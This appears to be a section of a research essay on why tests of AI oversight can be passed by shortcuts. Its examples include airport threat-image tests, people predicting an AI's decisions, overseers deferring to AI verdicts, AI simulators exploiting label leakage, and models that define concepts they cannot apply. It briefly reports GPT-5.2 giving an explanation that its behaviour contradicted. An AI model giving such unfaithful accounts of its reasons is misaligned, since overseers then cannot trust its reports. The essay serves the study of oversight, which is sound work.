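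In a pilot with renamed columns, the error message included the column's name. GPT-5 identified the cause every time, but 92% of its answers were unsupported. Hiding the logs made almost no difference to accuracy. When the researchers also made the symptom description vague, both accuracy and unsupported answers fell, which suggests the agents had been relying on the wording of the symptom. This clue is a shortcut, but it doesn't reveal that the fault was planted, because a column renamed by accident would produce the same message.

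### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Many airport baggage screeners take a planted-flaw test throughout their working day. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of inserted threats they catch. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the hit rate.

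Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million inserted threats and 728 screeners. They compared the screeners' hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of success in the covert tests.

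But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items, 79%, than of the inserted ones. The hit rate on inserted items is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many real threats they would catch. CatchBench has no equivalent of the covert tests for its planted faults.

### Inserted threats that look artificial

Some inserted threats show signs of having been inserted. Chiara Bassetti observed and interviewed security staff at an Italian airport for *Airport security contradictions* (2017), and reported that screeners recognised some of the images because they looked artificial. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. By the screeners' ratings, 24% of the images had a visible flaw in how the system had placed the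 threat. In some, the object seemed to pass through something solid, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. The screeners also rated 26% as unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) later tested how much the tells raised hit rates. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 83 other screeners searched the same 600 images, mixed with images that contained no threat. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but threats that passed through other objects were not, perhaps because a screener has to make out the threat before noticing that its position is impossible, and by then the tell no longer helps.

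The overall effect was small. Odd angles affected about one image in six, and the researchers estimate that without them the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Easy bags mattered much more. The hit rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers excluded threats inserted into sparsely packed bags and trays. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so most of the inflation seems to come from threats that are too easy, as with the crude bugs of the previous section. These estimates come from a statistical model of existing images, not an experiment that varied the tells, and newer three-dimensional scanners may produce different tells.

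### Whether screeners learn the library

A system with a fixed library of threats will eventually repeat them, and screeners might memorise the pictures instead of learning to recognise weapons. Laboratory studies show this can happen. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had 16 young adults, none of them described as screeners, search X-ray images for knives. Over four practice sessions with the same four knives, the hit rate rose from 71% to 80%. In a fifth session with four unfamiliar knives, it fell to 76%, so about half of the improvement carried over.

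Eye tracking showed that participants were no more likely to look at the knife after practice, but they recognised it more often when they did. Recognition was what declined when the knives were unfamiliar.

The evidence from airports is thin. University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005), a press release about similar experiments by the psychologist J. David Smith, mentions that British aviation security had seen the same pattern. Detection improved while test images repeated and dropped sharply when new ones replaced them. The release gives neither figures nor the size of the image library.

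Buser and colleagues found that hit rates rose over the four years they studied, but they couldn't separate the effect of familiar images from that of experience, training or better recruitment. Screeners rarely saw any one image. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images, one for each type of X-ray machine, and each object appeared from four angles. Screeners saw an average of 345 inserted threats every six months, split about evenly between the libraries. If the system used all the images equally, a screener would see a particular image about once in three years and a particular object a little more than once a year. Participants in McCarley's experiment saw each knife 60 times before the switch. Familiarity may still have helped at the airport, but probably less than it did in the laboratory.

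The obvious remedy is to rotate the library. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and according to the press release, the US Transportation Security Administration enlarged its libraries and planned to add new threats periodically. Smith's team recommended going further, so that threats almost never repeat. None of these studies compares hit rates at different replacement rates, so they don't show how much rotation is enough. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, because beyond that point most screeners score so well that the test hardly distinguishes them. By the last six months of their data, it took 189 inserted threats per screener to compare screeners as reliably as 93 had at the start.

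The studies don't isolate the effect of feedback either. Immediate feedback keeps screeners alert and lets them learn from mistakes, since real threats are too rare to teach them much. It also labels each inserted threat as fictional, so screeners can learn from repeated examples what fictional threats look like. Overseers could learn to recognize planted flaws in the same way if their employer planted them in AI-prepared work and revealed them immediately. Delaying the feedback would make this harder, but overseers would then spend longer believing that a planted flaw was real or that a flawed verdict was sound.

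## People who predict an AI's decisions but misdescribe its reasons

In forward simulation, a person predicts what an AI will decide. The test needs no planted flaws, so it has none of the tells that come with them. The examiner shows the person some of the AI's past decisions, often with explanations, and then presents new cases with the decisions hidden. The score is the share of correct predictions. Examiners assume that anyone who predicts well has worked out how the AI decides, but people can predict well for the wrong reasons. When AI systems take such tests, some pass without using the explanations.

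An overseer might predict an AI's loan refusals from applicants' incomes when the AI relies on their postcodes. The predictions will be right wherever low incomes coincide with the postcodes it refuses. The overseer may then approve refusals for a reason the AI never used, with no chance to object to the real one.

### A task that prior knowledge can't help with

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, built a forward simulation test in which participants could rely only on the explanations and some practice. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them unlabelled curves that a simulated AI had sorted into Class A and Class B. Each curve was a random walk, a line that drifts up and down by chance, with a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) added. The addition took up 15% of the curve, at a random position. The random walk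 also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't easily pick out the added one by eye.

The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay highlighting the part of the curve behind the AI's decision. It didn't show which class to choose, so participants still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness. At 100%, the highlighted region matched the added feature. At the other levels, the researchers shifted the region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature. Participants made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's decision after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback.

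| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Named the AI's rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Guessing would score .5 on average. Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Among participants given fully correct explanations, one cluster scored high and another did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody scored above .75.

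### Right predictions, wrong descriptions

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used, and two coders compared the answers with the true rule. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test decisions. Twelve of the 23 correctly named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. With a pass mark of 80%, all 23 would have passed, although nearly half of them could not say what the AI was doing.

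Luck doesn't explain those 11 people's scores. Someone guessing has about a 1 in 170 chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right, so in a group of 51 guessers, usually nobody would. Coding errors might account for a few of the 11 cases, since the coders initially disagreed on 27 of the study's 200 answers. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data.

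Other participants named the rule but had trouble predicting the AI's decisions. In the 85% group, only eight of the 17 people who named it scored .8 or more. The group's heatmaps were slightly off target, which may have made a correct rule harder to apply. The coders could also accept a brief mention of "peaks" as correct, so some of the 17 may not have fully understood the rule.

Participants' own ratings would not have helped an examiner much. They rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI works. Across the whole study, no rating had a correlation above .24 with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were higher, from .28 to .43, among people who saw fully correct explanations, but close to zero among the 28 of them who scored below .8. Splitting a group by its scores tends to weaken correlations, so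 this result is only suggestive. Still, 37% of participants in the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI works, though their average score was barely above guessing.

### A shortcut, or knowledge without words

The 11 may have relied on some feature of the curves that usually went with the right class. People use such shortcuts when the material allows it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people predict which of two political posts a social media feed would rank higher. Each participant studied a feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms and practised with feedback, but wasn't told how the algorithm worked. About 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right but described a rule that matched the real one weakly or not at all.

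Participants' wrong rules worked because many features of posts are correlated. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes, ranking them by replies, retweets or views gave the same answer for every pair the researchers compared. Other rules worked through odder coincidences. One participant scored 87% by ranking the post with fewer words higher, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others got near-perfect scores by ranking posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower, although the algorithm counted first-person pronouns. These participants seem to have accurately described their own method, which was different from the algorithm's.

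Such coincidences are much less likely with the curves in Baer's study. Neither the random walk nor the position of the added feature was related to the class, so a curve's overall trend, how much it varies and where the highlight falls are almost useless for predicting the class. Baer and colleagues give these as examples of wrong answers. Someone who named the overall trend and still got 16 predictions right was probably not relying on it.

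A few shortcuts would still work. For example, a participant could check whether the highlighted stretch lies mostly above or below the rest of the curve, which would often give the same answer as looking for a peak. The test was also short, so a shortcut that is right on only 70% of curves would score at least 16 out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

Baer and colleagues also suggest an alternative explanation, that some participants had learned the pattern but couldn't put it into words. Research on implicit learning, in which people learn something they can't state, makes this plausible. In *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning*, seven people who remained unaware of how a language's function words worked still judged 66% of trials correctly, which was better than chance. Seven others who had become aware judged 80% correctly.

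The unaware learners averaged well below 80%, so this kind of knowledge may not explain the highest scores in Baer's study. Some participants may have known what they were looking for but described it badly. *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation* points out that people can have conscious knowledge that the form of a test prevents them from conveying. Baer's participants had one open question to describe an abstract shape, in an online study that took most of them about 12 minutes.

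The design of the curves makes it unlikely that the 11 relied on something unrelated to the peaks and valleys, but it can't distinguish people who knew the rule from people who used a close substitute for it.

### A trial that would separate them

A further trial could use curves on which a participant's stated rule and the AI's rule give different answers. Suppose someone says that rising curves belong to Class A. The examiner shows them 20 new curves. Ten rise overall but have a highlighted valley, and ten fall overall but have a highlighted peak. A participant who follows the stated rule will get nearly all of them wrong, while one who uses the peaks and valleys will get nearly all of them right, whatever they said earlier. A score near 10 would suggest they used neither rule consistently.

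The examiner would have to collect the descriptions first, then choose curves to test each one. For example, to catch people who judge by the height of the highlighted stretch, the examiner could highlight a stretch that contains a valley but lies well above the rest of the curve.

Participants could also try to alter a case so that the AI decides differently. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes this task, called counterfactual simulation. Someone who knows the pattern would turn the highlighted peak into a valley and leave the rest of the curve unchanged. Finally, the examiner could replace the open question with a choice of several drawn patterns, which would help people who recognise the rule but can't describe it. This step has to come last because the drawings would reveal the rule.

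Confidence ratings for each prediction would help show whether participants' knowledge is unconscious, which Baer's general ratings could not. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* gives two signs of unconscious knowledge: people do better than chance even when they believe they are guessing, and their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Baer and colleagues themselves propose interviewing participants and asking them to think aloud as they work.

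Someone who passed such a trial would understand the AI's rule well enough to handle new cases. They would still have trouble overseeing the AI if they couldn't tell a colleague what it relies on or argue that it shouldn't. Baer's test didn't require this, because the simulated AI was always right and predicting its decision was the same as knowing the correct answer. Popowski and colleagues note that detecting an algorithm's errors often takes more knowledge of its inner workings than predicting its usual behaviour.

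### Deferring to the AI

When a test asks whether an AI's answer is correct, the simplest shortcut is to agree with the AI. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. This suggested that people could question a model and find its weak points. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that deference to the model helped produce the result.

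Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations, all about factual multiple-choice questions. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Those who sent none did best. The pattern recurred in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a second task, where participants answered questions about long stories. They had no time to read the stories in full, so they could not answer from their own knowledge.

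The researchers suggest that many people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, of which the model gets 20 right. The person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 50 are right, for a score of 80. The advantage disappears if the model improves until it can correctly answer every question the person can.

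The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, because they probably talk longer about harder questions, which they would be more likely to get wrong anyway.

### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly beforehand. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants answered 71% of the questions correctly after these discussions. They would have scored 75% if they had adopted the model's original answers.

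Some participants did exercise judgement. The model's original answer was wrong 192 times, and participants reached the right one in 72 of those cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so participants only had to follow it. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand also helped participants when the model was wrong, although it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

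In the main experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions. They stated how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

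GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants averaged 73% with the research points and 74% without them. They would have scored about the same by always agreeing with GPT-4, but the averages don't show that they always agreed. Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong.

Their confidence in wrong answers nevertheless rose when they read the AI's reasoning and rose again after they did their own research. Evidence can mislead anyone on a particular question, but people who weigh it well should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they investigate. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants who found no contrary evidence took that as support. One who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information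 which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The pattern persisted in a second wave of the experiment that paid $15 for each correct answer.

Poor guidance and unfamiliar subjects probably contributed. Experts judged that only 39% of the research points for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. Ten other people, who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. This wider spread is what one would expect if deferring to the AI moves strong and weak judges alike towards its own score, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer held anyone back.

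The participants were mostly judging questions outside their expertise, so specialists might defer less. Better forms of help may also work. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that debate between AI systems improved people's judgements of claims about COVID-19 and climate change by 4 to 10% compared with advice from a single AI. Recchia and colleagues say that their results are little evidence about such methods, because they tested only simple ones.

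### Why overall accuracy rewards deference

Suppose an AI assistant gets 90 of 100 verdicts right. One overseer agrees with all 100. Another checks each verdict, then rejects six of the ten wrong ones and eight of the 90 correct ones.

| Overseer | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Checks each verdict | 82 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 88% |

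The overseer who always agrees with the assistant gets the higher score, despite missing every error the assistant makes. If the assistant's accuracy improves to 99%, always agreeing scores 99% and still catches none of its errors. The shortcut baseline for this kind of test is therefore the AI's own accuracy, which rises as the AI improves. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with what people achieve when they simply consult the AI.

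An examiner can remove the reward for deference by averaging the overseer's success rates on the AI's correct and wrong verdicts. The overseer who always agrees then scores 50%, and the one who checks scores about 76%. This requires enough wrong verdicts to measure success on them, and an assistant that is right 90% of the time produces only 50 in 500. The examiner could plant more, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A test in which half the verdicts are wrong would also make overseers more suspicious than they are at work, where they have learned that the AI is usually right.

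## AI systems that pass prediction tests without using the explanation

Researchers comparing ways to explain an AI often give forward simulation tests to AI models instead of people. People are expensive to test, and their scores vary so much that small groups rarely show which explanations work better. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) had 30 online workers predict how an AI would classify film reviews, after studying 40 reviews with highlighted words meant to explain its decisions. Two groups saw highlights from established explanation methods and scored 68% and 69%. A third group saw random highlights and scored 75%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. By contrast, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 versions of a prediction test on the AI model GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

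If a model predicts an AI's decisions better with an explanation than without it, researchers infer that the explanation conveys how the AI decides. They also hope the explanation would help people, though there is little evidence for that. De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one study of human users with AI models and reached most of the same conclusions, but the results depended on the model and the set-up. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof people would rank explanation methods in the same order as AI models do. When an overseer relies on an AI assistant, a high score on such a test could also persuade an employer that the assistant understands the AI it checks.

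### The replicated test

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the ConSim test and found two shortcuts in it. In the test, one AI model (the simulator) predicts how another (the classifier) will sort short texts into classes. The researchers used six collections of texts, including biographies sorted by profession and film reviews sorted as positive or negative.

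The simulator first reads a description of the task and the names of the classes. It then studies 20 texts alongside the classifier's decisions and predicts the decisions on 20 new texts. Explanations can accompany the first two phases but not the third, where they could reveal the answer. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier classified half of them correctly.

They tried three types of explanation. Concept explanations describe patterns inside the classifier with lists of words, and show whether each pattern counts for or against a class. Attributions score each word of a text by how much it contributed to the decision. Rationales are justifications in ordinary sentences, written by a separate language model.

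Four models served as simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The first three averaged about 64% to 68%, with or without explanations. Concept explanations generally raised their scores by one to three percentage points. Attributions reliably raised only Qwen's score, and rationales didn't reliably raise any of the three. Llama scored lower with every type of explanation than with none, perhaps because it was the weakest of the four.

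### Solving the task instead of predicting the classifier

The researchers also tested the simulators with only the task description and the class names. They withheld the examples, the classifier's decisions and the explanations, yet simulators still scored above 0.7 on several collections. Because the classifier was wrong about half the texts, the score is

score = ½ × agreement where the classifier is right + ½ × agreement where it is wrong

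The classifier's errors make up half the test, so a simulator that always gives the true class matches all of the correct decisions and none of the errors, and scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the errors, even if it matches every correct decision. If it matches only 90% of the correct decisions, it has to match half of the errors.

The simulator had no information about this classifier, so it must have reached the same wrong answers on its own. Some texts would probably mislead any reader, such as a surgeon's biography that mentions patients and clinics but no operations. Some of the labels treated as correct may also be wrong. But where the mistakes are real, an assistant can make the same ones even if it is built on a different model from the AI it checks.

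On one collection of film reviews, the simulators did little except solve the original task. With only the task description and class names, all four matched the true sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews. Their agreement with the classifier was between 45% and 53%, about the level of chance, whatever else the researchers showed them.

Poché and colleagues propose that simulators answer mainly from prior knowledge of the task, and that explanations change their answers only slightly. Several other results fit this proposal. Predictions made with different combinations of examples and explanations agreed 77% to 90% of the time. Explanations helped most on texts whose classes are easily confused, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge is less useful. The obvious remedy, telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when its own answer would differ, generally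 lowered scores.

The simulators may also have read the explanations and learned little from them. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another offered "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. The simulator may have ignored both explanations, or it may have gained nothing from reading them, because a model that knows what dentists do learns nothing from "teeth" about when the classifier will misclassify a dentist. Poché and colleagues accept that their results don't prove the explanations went unused.

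### Explanations that reveal a hidden name

Researchers already suspected the first shortcut in 2025. *ConSim* found no clear benefit from explanations when the real class names were visible, and suggested that GPT-4o-mini "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts". To prevent this, the paper replaced the names with labels such as Class_0. A simulator that knows what surgeons do can't use that knowledge until it works out which label means "surgeon".

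Suppose a biography describes someone who performs heart operations. The simulator can identify a surgeon but can't determine whether the classifier's label for surgeons is Class_0, Class_1 or Class_2. An explanation then links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". The simulator can now translate its own answer into Class_0, which will often match the classifier's output. The explanation shows what the label stands for, but not which details lead the classifier to choose it or when the classifier mislabels a surgeon as a physician.

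Label leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the answer without conveying how the AI decides. Poché and colleagues built explanations that revealed which class each label stood for, and tested them with Qwen. When the class names were hidden, these explanations beat the best real concept method by 2.2 percentage points and beat having no explanation by 13.8 points. When the names were visible, they differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points, so their advantage with hidden names came from decoding the labels.

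Real methods can benefit in the same way. "Teeth" and "Dentistry" identify the dentist class almost as clearly as its name does, so replacing the class name with a synonym wouldn't stop the leak. The clear gains that *ConSim* reported with hidden names may also come partly from the simulator decoding the labels, which lets it go back to solving the original task.

### Earlier attempts to correct for leakage

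Leakage was a known problem in tests that show the simulator an explanation of the decision it has to predict. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) counted an explanation as leaking if the simulator could predict the AI's answer from it without seeing the question, though they did not consider this a fault in itself. They estimated that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% of the time on a task about how two sentences are logically related.

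To find out whether explanations added anything beyond the leak, they calculated

gain = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

They did this separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averaged the two:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain for leaking + gain for non-leaking)

On the sentence task, the simulator predicted 93.7% of answers correctly with one type of AI-written explanation, but the adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator. With explanations written by people, it predicted 98.4% correctly, and the adjusted score was 4.3 points.

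Hase and colleagues also compared the simulator with people by making predictions themselves for 600 examples. Their judgements correlated fairly well with the simulator's on which explanations leaked the answer (0.53), but less well on whether an explanation helped (0.29). Explanations that helped or confused the simulator often made no difference to a person. In a separate exercise, online workers rated the quality of explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Asking people which explanations they prefer would therefore have favoured explanations that leaked the answer.

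Pruthi and colleagues object that the adjusted score can break down. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, the remaining one determines half the score. Even at the 97% leakage estimated for people's explanations, 30 non-leaking explanations in 1,000 would count for as much as the other 970.

They also doubt that averaging solves the problem. Suppose a simulator answers 70% of the questions in the leaking group correctly without explanations, and all of them when the explanations state the answers. It gains 30 points on that group, which adds 15 points to the adjusted score even if the non-leaking explanations are useless.

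One proposed solution is to show explanations during training and withhold them during the test. To check it, the researchers made trivial explanations for film reviews by highlighting the first tenth of the words if the AI's answer was "positive" and the next tenth if it was "negative". Anyone who saw these highlights during the test could get a perfect score. With the highlights withheld, one model trained on 1,000 reviews scored 82.8%, compared with 91.5% for the same model trained without explanations. A weaker model gained six points from trivial highlights in one set-up, but it gained almost as much from random ones.

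*ConSim* also withholds explanations during the test, so they can't give away the answer to the case at hand. But a simulator that learned from an explanation during training that Class_0 means "surgeon" can still use that on every later case.

### Evidence that explanations can carry information

A model's explanations of its own answers may be more informative. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) collected three language models' answers to yes-or-no questions and the explanations the models gave. Two AI judges then predicted how each model would answer an altered question. If the original asked whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the new one might specify a sports car. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15.

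Much of this gain came from the judges attempting more questions, since they could decline to guess and a refusal counted as wrong. In one comparison, the weaker judge attempted 57% of questions without GPT-4's explanations and 91% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. The explanations may have supplied answers the judge lacked, or they may have led it to attempt questions it could already answer correctly.

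Hong and Roth also tested 28 volunteers, who had to guess every time. With the explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose descriptions differ in one or two details. Five other models saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, both with and without the tested model's explanation. Because the predicting models always saw the first answer, an explanation couldn't help them merely by restating it.

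Explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being predicted. To compare results from different starting points, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the normalised gain is 25%, because the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors. The 18 models' normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

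The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other four. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model's explanation could also provide. The small but consistent remainder suggests that a model's explanations can contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack.

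Some explanations misled the predictors. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were followed by wrong predictions from all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

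These results are compatible with the small gains that Poché and colleagues found. In their study, a separate model with no special access to the classifier's reasons wrote the rationales, and the simulators had to predict decisions on texts that were not close variants of the ones explained.

### Safeguards and what they leave open

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors than would occur naturally. If three-quarters of the test cases are errors, a simulator that always gives the true answer scores only 25%. But one that makes 40% of the same errors as the classifier, and otherwise gives the true answer, would score 55%. With only two classes, the imbalance also creates a shortcut, since always giving the wrong answer would score 75%.

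They also recommend testing an explanation that only names the class, as a shortcut baseline for leakage. A method that can't beat this baseline has not been shown to convey anything more than the class. However, the baseline doesn't measure how much of a real method's score comes from leakage. A method could score lower than the baseline and still convey something true about how the classifier decides.

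Two further recommendations are to repeat the test until the results are stable, reporting the size of each gain, and to use several simulators, preferably strong ones. Repetition reduces the role of chance, but simulators that take a shortcut can also produce stable results. Agreement between simulators is also weak evidence of understanding. Qwen, Gemma and Phi agreed on about 85% of their predictions, which could happen if all three were solving the original task instead of using the explanations. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, or they might just be better at the task. The study leaves this open because its simulators had no more than 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first.

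The remaining safeguard is to choose tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge, as Baer and colleagues did when they tested people with artificial curves. A simulator that passes such a test has probably learned something from the examples or explanations. It might still stop using them on familiar tasks, where it can answer from prior knowledge. Poché and colleagues did not try this safeguard, since all their texts were of kinds that the simulators had almost certainly seen in training.

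## Correct definitions and paraphrases without the ability to apply them

Some of Baer's participants predicted an AI's decisions well but named the wrong rule. People and AI models sometimes do the opposite, stating the right rule but then being unable to apply it. This matters for tests that ask overseers to explain a verdict in their own words, because someone can learn the right words without learning what they imply.

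In the essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, describes a teacher who asks why a metal plate beside a radiator feels warmer on the side facing away from it. A student who remembers phrases from the teacher's lessons that term answers, "Because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky calls this a password. It may earn credit because the teacher was hoping to hear it, but it doesn't help the student predict which side of the plate will be warmer. A student who applied the idea would expect the near side to be warmer and would notice that something was wrong.

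Yudkowsky accepts that a remembered phrase can be a first step if the student then asks what it predicts. A teacher can check this by having the student measure the plate's temperature at a few points and predict the next reading.

### Why a few questions can certify a person

Testing understanding thoroughly would take a very long exam. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define understanding a subject as answering questions about it well on average and almost never giving a ridiculous answer. If "almost never" means less than once in 1,000 questions, a candidate would have to answer about 3,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer before an examiner could be 95% confident that the candidate meets that standard. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that explanations can shorten the exam, because a person who explains one answer can presumably answer many similar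 questions.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examine when that presumption is safe. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. A haiku, for instance, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a single question exposes it.

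People misunderstand most concepts in only a few such ways, and an examiner can choose questions that catch all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest set of questions that does this a keystone. Let f\* be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if

any f in H that agrees with f\* on every question in S is f\* itself

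The guarantee covers only interpretations in H. An AI model might define a haiku correctly and still classify poems by a standard that no person who gave that definition would use. It would pass the test, and the examiner would wrongly credit it with understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have had nothing behind their facades.

People don't fit the argument perfectly either, because they can also know a definition without being able to apply it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams all the time. Studies of physics students support the objection. According to *A Framework for Understanding the Patterns of Student Reasoning Difficulties* (2015), about 80% of students at a typical American state university correctly answer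 some questions on Newton's third law, that forces come in equal and opposite pairs, but only about 20% correctly answer others. Students interviewed for *U-Shaped development of Newtonian concepts* (2010) still knew the law but couldn't work out which forces formed the pair in a new problem.

A correct definition alone doesn't show that a person understands a concept, because people can often state a definition they can't apply. But physics teachers have studied the mistakes such students make for decades and can write problems that expose them. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of mistakes for a newly released AI model.

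### Models that could define a concept but not use it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

| Task | Example | Answers collected | Wrong, where the model had defined the concept correctly |
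|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme, or near rhyme | 2,030 | 27.5% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 224 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a poem to make it a haiku | 791 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognised this when asked about the result.

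The paper reports the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on that task only, so that 1 means no better than guessing. The 40% failure rates on the other two tasks are the actual rates. The LessWrong post criticizes the doubling for inflating the numbers and halves all three, including the two that were never doubled.

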